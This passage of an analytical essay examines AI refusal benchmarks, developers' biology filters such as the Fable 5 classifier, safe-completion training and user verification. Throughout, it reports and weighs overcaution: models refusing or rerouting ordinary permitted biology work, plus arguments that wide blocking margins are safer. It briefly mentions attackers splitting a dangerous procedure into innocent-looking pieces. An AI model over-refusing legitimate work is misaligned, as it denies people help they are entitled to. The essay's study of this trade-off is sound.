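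BioTIER counts a reply as a refusal if the reply gives only general information instead of what the user asked for. It doesn't check whether an answer is correct or would help an attacker, so it measures a developer's policy rather than how much harm the policy prevents.

### Changes after release

Developers can adjust their filters without releasing a new model, so any single score describes a model only at the time of testing. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first run, three had changed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of hazardous prompts, up from 45.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter. The share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had become more permissive.

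SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, and it refused about 99% of the hazardous ones throughout. Over roughly the same period, Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered, already near 100%, rose slightly.

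Grok's change looks like a higher threshold. The change in Opus 5.5 looks like better judgement, but it could also be a higher threshold. If the old threshold was so low that the hazardous prompts all scored far above it, Anthropic could have raised it a long way without letting any of them through. The test can't distinguish better judgement from a higher threshold because it contains too few hazardous prompts that are difficult for Opus 5.5.

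Even after the improvement, Opus 5.5 answered fewer harmless prompts than any of the 52 models in the original study. Anthropic had released it with safeguards similar to those on Claude Fable 5.1, so over-refusal in biology increased as the models became more capable, and it has only partly decreased since.

### One score for both errors

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index that measures both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in a single score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a test of refusals alone would give its top score to a model that refused everything. The index draws on four public tests, including OR-Bench, and a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. The score is a weighted average in which refusals count for more.

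The weight given to each kind of error can determine which model ranks first. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 98%. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, 91.5 to 87.5. If refusing harmful requests counts double, the first scores higher, 90 to 89.3. Neither ranking is wrong, because the choice of weights is a judgment about how bad each kind of error is.

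The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Leaving out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement makes the scores easier to defend, but it means readers can learn little from them about dual-use biology, where over-refusal is worst. Artificial Analysis tests downloadable models without any safety classifier, because an attacker could run them that way. A company that offers such a model with its own filter may get quite different results.

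### The Fable 5 biology filters

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a developer deliberately over-refusing. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected its safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes everyone who uses the model for spreadsheets or software, and the figure for a biologist would have been close to 100%.

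According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic had promoted the model's abilities in drug discovery and scientific research. Researchers then found that it passed their questions to an older model, and complaints started at once. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the over-blocking as a running joke and mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task.

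Anthropic had reasons for starting so strictly besides the help that Fable 5 could give a malicious user. It argued that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. A more precise classifier would also have taken weeks or months longer to build, and everyone else would have had to wait for the model.

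In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then retrained it. In the company's own tests, this cut biology-related reroutings by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't say how many harmful requests the old and new versions caught, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from more accurate classification.

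Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic also kept what it calls a safety margin, a band of very likely harmless requests that the classifier still blocks. The company's own scientists didn't face the same limits. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results the company got from its Mythos and Opus models while such work was still blocked for Fable users.

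Since Opus 5 usually answers a rerouted question, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. For a question about symptoms, that difference may be slight. It is larger in research, where Fable's extra ability matters and people now run long automated jobs. If a job has 20 steps and each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm that stops the job, only 36% of jobs will finish.

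### Judging the answer

Developers have three main ways to improve on a single threshold for everyone. One, used by OpenAI, is to judge whether the answer is safe instead of guessing what the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two questions about setting off fireworks from a distance, which ask for the same technical details but differ in that one sounds slightly more sinister. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral version in full and refused the other. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the details even for the neutral version, and offered safety standards and a list of things to ask the manufacturer.

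During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a reward of

r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. Offering a good alternative counts as helpful. Suppose a complete answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation with useful alternatives scores 0.5 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, so the model learns to give the general explanation.

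To isolate the effect, OpenAI trained two models that were otherwise the same, one to refuse and one to give these "safe completions". On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two were about equally safe, but the second scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among the answers to these prompts that graders judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides the training method, so the method can't account for all of that difference.

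Yuan and colleagues show that a model can be more useful without being less safe, but mainly for people who are satisfied with a general answer. A virologist who needs the exact details gets only an explanation of why the model won't give them. The method also can't help when a separate filter blocks the request before it reaches the model. Such filtering blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5 in BioSecBench-Refusal. An attacker can also still ask for a dangerous procedure in pieces that each look safe.

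### Finer tiers and verified users

A second approach is to divide the subject more finely, as BioTIER does. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing top-tier material from training data as well as refusing to discuss it, so that developers can be less strict about most of the rest. This depends on experts agreeing on where to draw the lines. Every prompt in BioTIER passed three rounds of review, but Marshall and colleagues still describe the boundary as a gradient and accept that some cases are subjective. Some dangerous projects may also consist entirely of steps that harmless research needs.

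Shared tiers would make it harder for attackers to find a permissive model. They hardly need to search now, since DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. But if every developer used the same tiers, they might all overlook the same thing. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one top-tier theme, and that theme accounted for more than 40% of the mistakes made by the four strictest models.

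The third approach is to find out who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the text of a dual-use request isn't enough to decide whether to answer it, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same words. He proposes that models refuse such requests by default and answer users who have verified their identity or credentials. An identity check, which costs under $2 per person, might be enough for moderately risky subjects, while the riskiest would require a biosafety certificate.

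Verification also makes it harder to collect a dangerous procedure piece by piece, because the attacker would need credentials as well as clever questions. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. Like Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions, this is an average across users, most of whom never ask about biology.

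Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals looser safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name still reroutes many biology queries, and teams whose legitimate work this disrupts can apply to the program.

Verifying users has serious practical weaknesses. People can share or steal credentials, and a check can confirm someone's identity without revealing what they intend. Researchers in countries without recognised certificates may have no way to qualify, and a developer that links names to questions holds sensitive records. Verification should greatly reduce the share of users who want to cause harm, but those who remain have training and laboratories, so an answer may help each of them far more. If the share of malicious users fell a hundredfold, but an answer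 added a hundred times as much to each one's chance of success, the expected harm per answer would stay the same.

### Do the costs fall in the right place?

The laboratory trials suggest that a developer who took seriously the need for skills and materials would answer beginners' basic questions freely, be careful with detailed expert help, and be strict about helping anyone obtain dangerous materials or get around suppliers' checks.

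At launch, Fable 5's filters blocked elementary questions along with everything else. The August version does much better. Most of the requests it newly allows would hardly help an attacker, and it now blocks mainly professional work. BioTIER's top tier is also strict in the right place, because it includes requests for help obtaining dangerous pathogens and evading DNA order screening.

Other results fit less well with the idea that skill is the main obstacle. If it is, attackers gain least from conceptual answers, yet Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. In RefusalBench, the Claude models refused 84% of enzyme-design tasks involving harmless human proteins but only 10% of tasks that asked them to predict a harmless protein's structure. The difference makes some sense,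 because designing a protein is closer to making one than predicting its structure is. But the proteins were harmless, and a designer would still have to get the DNA made and do the experiments.

The critics' last premise is therefore true of professional biologists who want to use the most heavily protected models, but much less true of the general public, at least since August. Patrick Boyle, who co-wrote BioSecBench-Refusal, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "is one of frustration". Biologists can limit their losses by switching to a more permissive model, though it may be less capable.

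The users who lose most from refusals already have the skills and materials, so their losses support the critics less than they might seem to. Those losses are a better argument for funding verification than for relaxing the filters for everyone. The aim of verification would be to keep honest professionals from being restricted because of a risk posed by a few people.

Defenders of a wide margin argue that missing a harmful query can do far more damage than blocking a legitimate one. If the version of the invented filter with 1,500 false alarms also catches only 90 harmful queries instead of 99, it wrongly blocks about 8,500 fewer people but lets through nine more harmful queries. If each wrongful block wastes $5 of somebody's time, this version saves $42,500, or roughly $4,700 for each extra miss. But if each miss raised the chance of the earlier $10 trillion catastrophe by just one in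 a billion, the expected harm would be $10,000 per miss, and the stricter filter would be better.

Defenders of broad filters can also argue that a developer can fix false alarms later by loosening the filter, but can't take back an answer the model has already given. A safety margin also leaves room for error, since attackers constantly probe the boundary. And blocking biology broadly let Anthropic release Fable 5 to everyone else without waiting for a better classifier.

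These are good arguments for a wide margin at launch, but they weaken with time. The one-in-a-billion figure is a guess, so the calculation can't justify any particular width. The August rewrite also suggests that much of the original margin came from haste. And a margin protects only what attackers can't get from a more permissive model, so it already adds very little protection for much of BioTIER's hazardous material.
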